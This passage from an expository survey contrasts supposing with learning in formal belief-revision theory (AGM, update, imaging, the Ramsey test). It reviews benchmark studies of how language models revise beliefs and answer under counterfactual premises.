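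Zhao and colleagues suggest that supposers could not imagine well enough what it would be like to believe the premise. If so, the result shows a human limitation and does not tell us how people ought to suppose. It also differs from the Jones example, where the supposer uses the premise fully but gives up a different belief than the learner does. Bonanno is right to cite the experiments as evidence that supposing and learning differ, but they give little support to his account of why. They also allow a comparison between language models and people, since a model whose answers hardly change when it is asked to suppose a premise would be making a mistake that people make too.

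### The Oswald example

Treating supposition as one activity with one set of rules runs into trouble with a pair of sentences adapted from the philosopher Ernest Adams:

- Suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy.
- Suppose that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy.

The sentence with "didn't" naturally suggests that someone else shot Kennedy, because we know that he died of gunshot wounds, while the one with "hadn't" suggests that he would have left Dallas unharmed. Neither sentence gives the listener any new information, so the contrast between supposing and learning cannot explain why the conclusions differ.

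Eva and colleagues call a supposition with "didn't" indicative and one with "hadn't" subjunctive. Under an indicative supposition, a person should judge as they would if they learned the premise was true. Under a subjunctive supposition, they should judge how things would be if a small miracle or an ideal intervention had made the premise true, whether or not anyone noticed. Each kind has one theory for accepting or rejecting sentences and another for assigning probabilities.

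| Supposition | Accepting or rejecting | Assigning probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Indicative ("didn't") | AGM revision | Conditionalization |
| Subjunctive ("hadn't") | Update | Imaging |

Revision uses a single plausibility ordering for the agent's whole belief set and selects the most plausible worlds where the premise is true. Update, which Katsuno and Mendelzon axiomatised, starts from each world the agent considers possible and finds the closest world to it where the premise is true. The agent then accepts whatever holds in all the worlds found this way. Computer scientists developed update to handle reports that the world had changed, and Eva and colleagues note that it is not usually presented as a theory of supposition.

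In the Oswald example, in revision we work out what most plausibly happened if Oswald is innocent. The evidence that someone shot Kennedy is overwhelming, so we conclude that another person did. In update, we start from the world as we believe it to be, with Oswald firing and hitting Kennedy, and change as little as possible to make it true that he didn't shoot Kennedy. A world where his shot missed is closer to the believed world than one with a second gunman, so Kennedy survives.

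### The same premise with probabilities

Suppose a person assigns probability 0.95 to Oswald alone having shot Kennedy, 0.04 to someone else having done it, and 0.01 to nobody having done it. For simplicity, each possibility is a single world.

Conditionalization removes the worlds where the premise is false and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. In symbols, the probability of X on the supposition S is

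c(X | S) = c(X ∧ S) / c(S)

The premise that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy has a probability of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Given this premise, the probability that someone else did it is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80, and the probability that nobody did is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20.

Imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1976, moves the probability of each world where the premise is false to the closest world where it is true. Worlds where the premise is true keep the probability they already had. If the closest such world to the one where Oswald shot Kennedy is the one where nobody did, its entire 0.95 probability moves there. "Nobody did" rises to 0.95 + 0.01 = 0.96, and "someone else did" stays at 0.04.

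| | Before | Conditionalization | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oswald alone shot Kennedy | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone else did | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Nobody did | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.96 |

A probability of 0.80 for "someone else did" is right for "suppose Oswald didn't" but badly wrong for "suppose Oswald hadn't". The reverse is true of 0.04. An experimenter who uses the same answer key for both questions will therefore mark a correct answer wrong.

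Both rules make a minimal change, but they minimise different things. Conditionalization preserves the ratios between the remaining possibilities, so "someone else" is still four times as likely as "nobody" after the supposition. Imaging does not preserve that ratio, but it moves probability only to the closest world where the supposition is true. It also requires a judgement about which world is closest, because the person's probabilities do not determine this. Someone who thought that a second gunman had been waiting in case Oswald missed might regard "someone else did" as the closest world, and imaging would then give it a probability of 0.99.

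This disagreement matters for decision theory. Evidential decision theorists evaluate an action by conditionalizing on it, while causal decision theorists use subjunctive supposition, for which imaging is the standard treatment. Levi objected to Collins partly because he thought imaging especially unsuitable for practical decisions.

To compare these probabilities with AGM, Eva and colleagues assume that a person accepts a sentence when its probability reaches some threshold above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, the person in the example accepts "someone else did" under conditionalization and "nobody did" under imaging, which matches revision and update respectively. With a threshold of 0.9, the person still believes that Oswald did it but accepts neither alternative under the indicative supposition, because 0.80 is below the threshold.

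A high threshold can also break Vacuity. Suppose a traveller believes anything they give a probability of at least 0.9, and gives 0.92 to the train being on time. They give snow a probability of 0.2, and on the supposition of snow, the chance of an on-time train falls to 0.7. Snow is compatible with everything the traveller believes, so Vacuity requires them to keep expecting the train to be on time. Conditionalization allows them to stop because 0.7 is below the threshold, which seems more sensible. Eva and colleagues prove that conditionalization satisfies all eight AGM postulates if the accepted sentences are always consistent and logically closed and the threshold is no higher than about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. Goodman and Salow, in *Belief revision normalized*, argue more generally that the logic of rational belief revision is much weaker than most theorists suppose.

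A researcher who measures a language model's stated beliefs as probabilities has to choose a threshold for what counts as a belief before applying AGM. With a threshold of 0.9, a model could violate Vacuity even if it handled every probability correctly.

### Where revision and update conflict

The Oswald answers differ, but neither violates an AGM postulate. The agent believes Oswald shot Kennedy, so the premise that he didn't contradicts K, and an ordering can rank either alternative next, that someone else shot Kennedy or that no one did. AGM and update require different answers when K leaves something open.

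Eva and colleagues give an example with a woman called Philippa, who looks into a dark room containing a book and a magazine. She knows that one is on the table and the other on the floor, but can't see which is which. She thinks to herself, "Suppose that the book were on the floor." Two worlds are compatible with her beliefs:

1. The book is on the floor and the magazine is on the table.
2. The book is on the table and the magazine is on the floor.

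Revision rules out world 2 and keeps world 1, so Philippa should accept that the magazine is on the table. AGM requires this because the premise is compatible with K, so Vacuity applies. Update also keeps world 1, but it replaces world 2 with the closest world where the book is on the floor, and in that world the magazine is on the floor too. Philippa should then leave open where the magazine is. Eva and colleagues consider this the right answer for a subjunctive supposition, since moving a book does not move a magazine. If Philippa had instead supposed that the book *is* on the floor, she would have been right to conclude that the magazine is on the table.

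Bonanno's own model of supposition begins as update does, by going from each state the agent considers possible to the closest states where φ is true. To satisfy Vacuity, Bonanno adds a condition on closeness. If the agent considers φ possible, the closest φ-states must share everything true in all the φ-states the agent already considers possible. In Philippa's case, this forbids the step to "both on the floor". The condition is reasonable if closeness reflects what she would conclude from evidence, but not if it reflects what would happen to the magazine.

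One response is that revision and update are the same operation applied to different sentences. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern replace each sentence with dated versions, such as "the book is on the floor at time 1" and "the book is on the floor at time 2". Update then comes very close to satisfying AGM's requirements, failing only the requirement that the plausibility ordering rank all possibilities. Philippa's belief that exactly one item is on the floor concerns time 1, so if someone moves the book at time 2, nothing follows about the magazine at time 2. Eva and colleagues find this persuasive for changes of belief but still find the distinction between revision and update useful for supposition. Someone who asks what would have followed if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy is not reporting a later event, although one could translate the question into a story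 about an intervention in 1963.

Neither revision nor update handles an example of Levi's well. An agent believes that someone tossed a coin and that it landed heads. Levi's intuition is that, supposing someone had tossed the coin, it might have landed either way. But the agent already believes the premise, so revision changes nothing and the answer is "heads". Update gives the same result because, by its Stability postulate, supposing what one already believes also changes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a solution that uses a belief base instead of the whole of K. The agent first removes the belief that someone tossed the coin, which also removes "it landed heads", since that implies a toss. The agent then restores only the belief that someone tossed the coin.

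### Choosing a standard for a model's answer

A test of a model should therefore specify which kind of supposition it uses. Grammatical mood is only a partial guide. Eva and colleagues acknowledge that the indicative and subjunctive do not line up perfectly with the two kinds of supposition. Bonanno instead links mood to the agent's beliefs, finding the indicative more natural when the agent considers φ possible and the subjunctive more natural when the agent believes φ is false. On his account, a user who writes "suppose Paris *were* in Italy" may only be signalling that they know it isn't.

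Whether a person learns something or only supposes it can affect which of their other beliefs they should keep. If they found out that Paris is in Italy, they would have to conclude that atlases, news reports and their own memories were wrong, and they might reasonably begin to doubt where Lyon is. If they only imagined that Paris were in Italy, they would have no reason to doubt their sources and could leave Lyon in France. A model that became less sure about Lyon would be making a mistake in the imagined case, but perhaps not after the discovery.

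Experimenters can reduce the ambiguity by writing "suppose you found out that" or "suppose things had gone differently, so that". They can also ask the same question both ways. A model that assigns "someone else did" a probability of about 0.80 under one wording and 0.04 under the other is distinguishing the two kinds of supposition, whereas a single answer could come from either rule or from neither. For subjunctive questions, asking which alternative the model treats as closest also helps, because an unexpected probability may come from an unusual but defensible choice of alternative.

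### How a supposition ends

AGM says very little about a second revision that contradicts the first, because it does not constrain how the agent ranks possibilities in between. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, show that this permits improper responses to sequences of observations and propose four more postulates. Darwiche and Pearl also state them as conditions on the plausibility ordering. After a revision by φ:

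1. Worlds where φ is true keep their order among themselves.
2. Worlds where φ is false keep their order among themselves.
3. If a world where φ is true was more plausible than one where φ is false, it remains so.
4. If a world where φ is true was at least as plausible as one where φ is false, it remains so.

The second postulate bears on what happens when an agent accepts a premise and then rejects it. In terms of belief sets, it requires that if ψ contradicts φ, then (K∗φ)∗ψ = K∗ψ. The agent should end up where it would have been if it had never heard φ. (Strictly, the postulate applies to epistemic states, which include the ordering.)

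Let ψ be ¬φ, so that the agent learns φ and then learns that φ is false. By the postulate, (K∗φ)∗¬φ = K∗¬φ. If K already contains ¬φ, revising it by ¬φ changes nothing, so the result is K. For example, if an agent believes that Paris is in France, learns that it is not, and then learns that it is after all, the agent recovers every belief it lost.

This does not work if K was neutral on φ. Suppose an agent with no opinion on whether it is raining in Paris (φ) learns that it is raining and then that it is not. Under the postulate, its beliefs should now be K∗¬φ, which equals K+¬φ by Inclusion and Vacuity. The agent has not returned to K, because it has gained the belief that it is not raining and whatever follows from that.

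The agent could instead contract by φ, which means giving up the belief that it is raining without accepting the opposite. Contraction adds the most plausible worlds where φ is false to those the agent considers possible. This restores K for the neutral agent, because the second postulate has preserved the plausibility order of the worlds where φ is false. It does not restore K for the agent who originally denied φ, because that agent now has no opinion on it. Neither method restores K when the agent believed φ from the start.

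| What K said about φ | Accept φ, then accept ¬φ | Accept φ, then give φ up | Suppose φ, then drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied it | K | No opinion on φ | K |
| Was neutral | K with ¬φ added | K | K |
| Accepted it | Denies φ | No opinion on φ | K |

The last column needs no postulate about repeated revision, because supposing φ never changes K.

The second postulate is also controversial as a rule for learning. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* connects it with Recovery, AGM's much disputed principle that an agent who gives up a sentence and then accepts it again should regain all its old beliefs. The postulate can make an agent forget too much. Suppose a reliable electrician says that both lamps in a room work and later reports that the first one is broken. The report contradicts the earlier statement, so the postulate requires the agent to discard everything it learned from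 that statement, including that the second lamp works. This loses good information if the agent was learning. If it had only supposed that both lamps work, it should keep nothing from the premise, because it had no evidence for either half.

The table also suggests a test for language models. A model that treats "setting that aside" as a denial of the premise will still answer correctly that Paris is in France, because it already believed the premise was false. To reveal the mistake, an experimenter could use a premise on which the model has no opinion, such as that a fictional stranger's coat is red. After the supposition ends, the experimenter would ask what colour the coat is, and the model should say that it doesn't know. Answering "red" would suggest that the premise is still in force, while "not red" would suggest that the model has taken the exit cue as information about the coat.

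### The Ramsey test

The connection between suppositions and conditionals goes back to a footnote by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In Stalnaker's version, a person decides whether to accept "if A, then B" by adding A hypothetically to their beliefs, adjusting the others to stay consistent, and seeing whether B is then true. In AGM's notation, with A > B for the conditional, the Ramsey test is:

A > B is in K if and only if B is in K∗A

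The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces several major theories of conditionals, including those of Stalnaker, Adams and Gärdenfors, to this idea. The test appears to let an experimenter replace a supposition with one direct question, because asking a model "if A, is B true?" should give the same result as asking it to suppose A and then asking about B.

Gärdenfors proved that the Ramsey test conflicts with AGM. Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* sets out the proof, which uses Success, Consistency and Preservation. Preservation is the part of Vacuity that requires an agent to keep all its beliefs when the premise is compatible with them.

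The first step shows that the Ramsey test makes revision monotonic, meaning that whenever a belief set G is contained in a belief set K, G∗A is contained in K∗A. If B is in G∗A, then by the Ramsey test A > B is in G. It is therefore also in K, so by the Ramsey test again B is in K∗A.

Take an agent with no opinion about the weather in the Swedish cities of Uppsala and Lund. Let G be its beliefs after learning that it is raining in Uppsala, H its beliefs after learning that it is snowing in Lund, and K its beliefs after learning both. G and H both seem to be contained in K. Let R be the premise that it is not both raining in Uppsala and snowing in Lund.

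1. R is compatible with G, so by Preservation G∗R still contains "it is raining in Uppsala".
2. R is compatible with H, so by Preservation H∗R still contains "it is snowing in Lund".
3. By monotonicity, K∗R contains both.
4. By Success, K∗R also contains R, which says that they are not both true.
5. K∗R is therefore inconsistent, which Consistency forbids because K and R are each consistent.

Gärdenfors concluded that theorists must give up either the Ramsey test or Preservation. Levi proposed a third option, which was to exclude conditionals from belief sets because, he held, they are neither true nor false. An agent can still accept "if A, then B" because B is in K∗A, but the conditional does not become a member of K, so the first step of the proof fails.

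Lindström holds that conditionals are true or false but argues that what they mean depends on the speaker's beliefs. Someone who knows that Bizet was French but not where Verdi came from can truly say, "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French." Someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian can truly say, "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Bizet was Italian." The same sentence can therefore express different propositions for the two speakers, and an agent who accepts it in one belief state need not accept it in a larger one.

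This seems right about the weather example. In G, the agent accepts "if it is not both, it is raining in Uppsala", and in H it accepts "if it is not both, it is snowing in Lund". When it learns both facts, it has to give up at least one of these conditionals. G and H are contained in K if we count only beliefs about the weather, but not if we also count the conditionals. Lindström gives a simpler case, in which a person believes that an old oak will survive if there is a storm tomorrow, and then learns that the tree is full of termites. The person gives up the conditional without giving up any fact they already believed.

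Another proposal, by Rott and by Charles Cross, changes the underlying logic so that adding premises can remove conclusions. In *Notes to The Logic of Conditionals*, Arlo-Costa (2007) reports that some models of this kind still lead to triviality.

Update avoids the contradiction by giving up Preservation. Under its characteristic postulate, Compositionality, if a belief set is the intersection of two others, updating it gives the intersection of the results of updating those two. Monotonicity follows, because if G is contained in K, then G is the intersection of G and K, so updating G gives only sentences that also result from updating K. Preservation can fail because updating G by R need not keep "it is raining in Uppsala". One of the worlds compatible with G has rain in Uppsala and snow in Lund, and the closest world to it where R is true may be one where the rain has stopped. Update departs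 from AGM in the same way in Philippa's case, where it lets her give up the belief that exactly one item is on the floor.

Lindström limits the AGM version of the Ramsey test to conditionals about how a person would change their mind. Someone with good evidence that either the butler or the gardener committed a murder can accept "if the butler didn't do it, the gardener did", but has no reason to accept "if the butler hadn't done it, the gardener would have". Experiments that compare a conditional question with a supposition should therefore use the same kind of "if" in both.

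Tests for leakage also need to keep the background facts the same. If a model says in an empty context that the oak would survive a storm, and later says it would not, the model may have read about the termites in between. A change in its conditional answers after a supposition is evidence of leakage only if nothing else in the conversation gave it a reason to change them.

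## How models revise when they are told something new

Most experiments on belief revision in language models present the new premise as information. The model reads some facts, draws a conclusion, is told something new and answers again. These experiments test learning, but they also show whether a model can change the beliefs that a premise affects and leave the others alone, which it also has to do when it is asked to suppose a premise.

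### Scoring models against the postulates

*AGM-Bench* (2026) uses 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios to test seven models on six AGM postulates and on Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revision. The models usually accepted the new information (Success) and avoided contradictions (Consistency), but they systematically violated the two conditions that the benchmark calls Inclusion and Preservation.

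When models had to revise repeatedly, they made two further errors. They held on to information that had been retracted, and they gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, both trained to reason at length before answering, did better than standard chat models on single revisions but deteriorated faster over several. Both came out in January 2025, so the comparison may not hold for current models.

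The meaning of these violations depends on how the benchmark defines its conditions. The benchmark describes Inclusion as "minimal change", but the formal postulate only limits what an agent may add. Any revision satisfies it when the new information contradicts K, so a violation requires new information that is compatible with K. For example, a model violates Inclusion if it learns that a door is open and concludes that someone is at home, when nothing in K connects the two. If the benchmark also counts unnecessary changes after a contradiction, it applies a stricter condition than AGM's.

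The term "Preservation" is also used inconsistently. *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) treats it as another name for Vacuity, but *AGM-Bench* lists the two separately and describes Preservation as the "stability of unrelated beliefs". That description is much closer to Parikh's axiom P, which is not one of the AGM postulates.

Adding a relevance condition is sensible. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) calls the six basic postulates "much too permissive" on their own, and the benchmark leaves out postulates 7 and 8, which would have made them stricter. But with the relevance condition added, high failure rates on Preservation are evidence that models change too much, and only weak evidence that they violate AGM.

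### Tests with one right answer

AGM usually permits several results, which makes answers hard to score. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which the evidence always determines a single correct belief state. Each task comes with a finite list of hypotheses, called the belief space. After every turn, the model must name all the hypotheses still consistent with the evidence, and a program checks that the set is exactly right.

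There are two tasks. In Circuit Diagnosis, the hypotheses are faults, such as a battery with no output, and the evidence is instrument readings. Rule Discovery adapts the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, in which a hidden rule labels each triple of numbers "yes" or "no". The table shows how four possible rules would label three triples.

| Rule | (3, 8, 1) | (−1, 7, 8) | (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
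| The numbers ascend | No | Yes | Yes |
| Their sum is above 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their range is at most 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Their product is positive | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the model learns that the first triple gets "no". This leaves the ascending rule and the range rule. The second triple gets "yes", which leaves only the ascending rule. The third also gets "yes", which changes nothing, so the model should keep its answer. Then the first triple's answer is corrected to "yes". The model now has to drop the ascending rule and bring back the sum rule, which it had excluded three turns earlier.

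AGM alone would not require that last answer. Before the correction, the agent believes that the rule is "ascending". The new information contradicts this and is compatible with both the sum rule and the product rule, so an ordering could favour either. The product rule fails only because it gives the wrong label to the second triple, and no postulate requires the agent to keep that evidence once the premise contradicts K. BeliefTrack has a unique answer because its program treats the evidence as a belief base, replacing one item and working out the consequences again.

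Xu and colleagues measure three kinds of failure:

- Failed Stay: the evidence leaves the correct set unchanged, but the model gives a wrong one.
- Failed Update: a correction changes the correct set, and the model does not arrive at the new one.
- Failed Isolation: the model answers correctly when it sees only the evidence, but wrongly when the conversation also contains irrelevant remarks.

The irrelevant remarks encourage the model in its current answer, invoke an authority against the evidence, or apply emotional or time pressure. Appeals to authority did the most damage.

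In a pilot study with 135 Rule Discovery examples that contained such remarks, Qwen3.5-Plus got 46.7% wrong, DeepSeek-V3.2 31.9% and GPT-5.2 20.0%. The main experiments used two much smaller models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 97% to 99% of samples by every measure. In Rule Discovery, Qwen3.5-9B failed on 47.0% of the Stay samples and 60.0% of the Update samples.

These percentages overstate how often a user would see an error, because in the main experiments the researchers ran each sample three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. If a model erred in 19% of runs and the runs were independent, it would fail on about 47% of samples.

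### Adding a belief and taking one back

Xu and colleagues found that untrained models more often failed to update when more turns separated a faulty piece of evidence from its correction. The models also drifted away from correct answers as redundant evidence accumulated. In both cases, the context window contained the model's earlier answers along with the evidence, and a model that relied on those answers would have missed the correction.

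*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) tests separately how models respond to adding and removing support for a conclusion. Each test gives the model a short logic problem, makes one small edit to the premises and asks the same question again. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when the edit added a premise supporting the conclusion, but always wrong when the edit removed such a premise or added one that defeated the conclusion. Across all edits that should have changed a correct first answer, the model kept that answer 60% of the time.

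These experiments are small, with 20 or 30 problems per model and no model above roughly 4 billion parameters. They still show why accuracy alone can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B never kept an outdated "true" or "false" after an edit, but only because it answered "uncertain" to everything. Phi-4-mini, the best of the four, revised correctly in 85% of cases but sometimes changed its answer after an irrelevant edit.

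*ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025) extends this kind of test to longer conversations, in which each turn adds or removes facts and rules and the model has to reconsider its conclusion. It found that current models often failed to stay logically consistent as the premises changed. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) reports a related tendency in models to continue a learned line of deduction after someone deletes an essential rule or introduces a contradiction. GPT-4o resolved only 56.0% of the contradictions in that paper's test.

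Models sometimes label new evidence as weakening a conclusion but still give that conclusion as their answer. In *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for conclusions that later evidence can defeat, GPT-5-mini correctly labelled new evidence as weakening a conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. *DERELAB* treats this as confirmation bias. The yes-or-no format may explain part of the gap, since evidence can weaken a conclusion and still leave it likely enough to accept.

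BeliefTrack leaves less room for that explanation, because every hypothesis is either consistent with the evidence or not. Xu and colleagues stopped conversations at various points and asked the model to rank all the hypotheses. Hypotheses that a correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom of the ranking. In other cases, the model ranked a correct hypothesis first but still left it out of its answer. Some failures arise when the model weighs the hypotheses, and others when it turns its ranking into an answer.

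Most of these tests check one conclusion at a time and would miss unwanted changes to others. *DeFAb* (2026) proposes a way to detect such changes by having the model edit an explicit theory of facts, strict rules, and default rules that allow exceptions. In one task, the theory makes a wrong prediction because an exception is missing, and the model has to repair the theory. A program then recomputes the theory's predictions, which exposes changes that the model did not mention. Researchers could apply the same method to a supposition by asking a model to write out everything it would change.

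### Prompting, training and steering

Xu and colleagues first tried to reduce the failures by instructing the model to keep a list of the valid evidence, ignore everything else, recheck every hypothesis at each turn and restore hypotheses after a correction. The instructions helped Qwen2.5-7B in some cases, cutting its Stay failures in Circuit Diagnosis from 99% to 48%, but made Qwen3.5-9B slightly worse on four of the six measures.

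They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward was the size of the overlap between the model's set and the correct one, divided by the size of the two sets combined:

R = |Ŝ ∩ S\*| / |Ŝ ∪ S\*|

Here Ŝ is the model's set and S\* is the correct set. A model that named the ascending and sum rules when only the sum rule was correct would score ½. Each model was trained on one of the two tasks and then tested on both. The table gives the percentage of samples on which Qwen3.5-9B failed.

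| | Rule Discovery: Stay | Update | Isolation | Circuit Diagnosis: Stay | Update | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| Prompt | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| Trained on Rule Discovery | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Trained on Circuit Diagnosis | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

Training reduced failure rates by an average of 70.9% across both models. The reduction was about 87% on the task a model had trained on and 55% on the other task. Isolation failures also fell sharply, although no training example contained irrelevant remarks. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

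The training in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* was similarly effective and brought models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters close to the maximum score on its held-out problems. Small models can evidently learn to revise correctly in a narrow setting, so the failures do not reflect a fixed limit of language models. It is less clear how far the skill extends. BeliefTrack's two tasks differ in content, but both provide a list of hypotheses and explicitly marked corrections, which a user in an ordinary conversation does not.

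Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. Xu and colleagues collected cases that the trained model got right and the original got wrong, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations just before the answer. They then added this average vector to the original model's activations on new cases. Failures fell by 46.1% on average, with a much larger drop in Rule Discovery (about 73%) than in Circuit Diagnosis (19%). This method can't replace training, because computing the vector requires the trained model. The result suggests that part of what training changed is simple enough to reproduce by adding a single vector.

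### Revising when needed and holding firm when not

The concern that models might revise too little or too much goes back to Belief-R, a dataset that Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*. It follows an experiment by the psychologist Ruth Byrne. A reader learns that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. The reader concludes that she will study late. A third premise then adds another condition:

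- If the library stays open, she will study late in the library.
- If she has textbooks to read, she will study late in the library.

The first version makes most people withdraw the conclusion, because the library might be closed. The second gives her another reason to go, so the conclusion stands. Belief-R has 1,074 problems where the model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it.

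Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models. The smallest could not reliably draw the first conclusion, so the researchers looked for revision only in models that drew it correctly at least 75% of the time. They scored each of these models by averaging its accuracy on problems where it should keep the conclusion and problems where it should withdraw it. The best reached about 50%, the same score a model would get if it never revised, with 100% on the first kind of problem and 0% on the second. Many of the smaller models almost never revised, and those that withdrew conclusions more often when they should also tended to do so when they shouldn't. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference.

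Under AGM, though, never revising is correct on these problems if the premises are read literally. "She will study late" already implies "if the library stays open, she will study late", so the third premise is in K before anyone states it. By Inclusion and Vacuity, K should not change. People withdraw the conclusion because they think the speaker is hinting that the library may be closed, or because they read the first premise as describing what normally happens. Wilie and colleagues acknowledge that the new premise does not state a necessary condition, and they used a majority vote of human annotators to decide which answers were correct. A low score on Belief-R may therefore mean that a model interprets conditionals more literally than people do.

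BeliefTrack, which came later, avoids this ambiguity because the right answer does not depend on a hint. Its results suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable. Training Qwen3.5-9B on Rule Discovery reduced both kinds of failure, with failures to stay falling from 47% to 6% and failures to update from 60% to 8%.

A model may also give a wrong answer after a revision because it is bad at logic, not because its beliefs are inconsistent. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, remove this confound with multiple-choice questions in which any option the model picks counts as correct. The model can then fail only by being inconsistent with its choice as the text continues. They found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, though it also increased the number of logical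 failures.

### From learning to supposing

In a closed world such as BeliefTrack's, the premises are about invented rules or faults, so the model has few background beliefs that could interfere. This makes the test cleaner but removes the main difficulty of a counterfactual question, where the premise conflicts with what the model learned in training. A model could track number rules perfectly and still answer that the Eiffel Tower is in France when told to suppose it is somewhere else.

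*文脈内知識は LLMの信念体系に整合的に統合されるか？* ("Is in-context knowledge coherently integrated into LLMs' belief systems?"; Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Its benchmark, TempRIPPLE, gives a model facts that became true after its training and checks whether it also adjusts related beliefs and keeps the ones that should stay. The results suggest that current models don't do this coherently. But the new facts are still information that the model should go on believing.

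When a premise is offered as information, a model may also be right to reject it. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that evidence from external tools helped when a model's initial belief in the right answer was weak and hurt when that belief was strong. The paper recommends protecting strong beliefs unless the tool offers stronger support. That policy would be a mistake when the model is asked to suppose a premise, because the strength of a belief is then no reason to keep it against the premise. Training a model to resist bad evidence could conceivably make intrusion worse, unless the model also learned to distinguish suppositions from information.

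Corrections are the closest these tests come to the end of a supposition, because the model has to stop using a sentence that is still in its context window. A correction gives the model more information than an exit cue does, since it states which item was wrong and what replaces it. The reason to stop using the sentence is also different. After a correction, the model should revise its beliefs because the earlier evidence was false, whereas after a supposition it should have nothing to revise, because supposing the sentence should not have changed its beliefs.

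BeliefTrack's format would allow a direct comparison between supposition and correction. In the example with the three triples, the model begins with the ascending rule. An experimenter could ask it to suppose that the first triple had been a "yes", which should lead it to the sum rule, and then write "setting that aside", which should return it to the ascending rule. In a second version, with the same right answers at every step, the experimenter would present the change as a correction and later withdraw it. A model that failed only in the first version would have trouble with the exit cue, while one that failed in both would have more general trouble restoring what it had ruled out.

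## How models answer while the premise is in force

To answer well under a false premise, a model needs both contextual override and selective retrieval, two abilities that Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder distinguished. In their experiments, commercial models and small models trained from scratch failed in different ways.

### Premises about cause and effect

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with short prompts. In each prompt, they told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether some event "logically" causes a further event. The model had to answer yes or no, so guessing would score 50%.

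| What the premise does | Example premise | Example question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause infrastructure damage? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | About 50% |
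| Has no bearing on the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

Some of these questions have more than one defensible answer, so the errors behind the score of about 50% may not all be due to intrusion. The expected answer to the desert question is yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But a model could accept that rain makes deserts expand, keep its belief that too much rain rots cacti, and answer no. As with the Eiffel Tower question, the answer key assumes a plausibility ordering that AGM does not require. In this case, the ordering protects the link between deserts and cacti.

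The errors on new information are harder to excuse. The premise about Timmy is compatible with K, so by Vacuity the model should keep believing that vegetables are healthy and draw the conclusion. Yamin and colleagues suggest that models may weakly expect rain not to affect what children eat, in which case the premise would mildly contradict their beliefs. The wording may also have contributed to the errors, since rain does not "logically" cause good health, and the first event in a causal chain is not always a cause of the last.

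The irrelevant premise given as an example is true, so a high score on such premises shows that the model can ignore a distraction, but not that it would still say that Lyon is in France while supposing that Paris is in Italy.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90%, but barely improved its accuracy on contradictions. Yamin and colleagues suspected that developers' training was partly responsible, because it rewards models for agreeing with known facts. To rule this out, they trained small models from scratch.

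### What fine-tuning did to stored knowledge

The small models learned an artificial network of facts, in which relations linked one entity to another. The training data contained single facts, analogous to "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is in France", and some of the conclusions that follow from combining two of them. Training continued until the models could also draw two-step conclusions that were absent from the training data.

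The researchers then fine-tuned the model on counterfactual questions, divided equally between three types:

- The premise changes the first step, as in "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?"
- The premise changes the second step, as in the question about the Eiffel Tower if Paris were in Italy.
- The premise is irrelevant, as in asking about the Eiffel Tower if New York were in Canada.

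The model quickly learned to repeat the entity that the premise had introduced. This shortcut always works when the premise changes the second step, because the premise names the answer. In the Eiffel Tower question, a model can answer "Italy" without using the fact that the tower is in Paris. An experimenter can rule out copying by asking a question whose answer does not appear in the prompt, such as which language the tower's staff would speak.

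Accuracy on the second-step questions fell with more training. The model learned to use the premise but not to distinguish relevant premises from irrelevant ones. It never did well on irrelevant premises, although they made up a third of its fine-tuning data.

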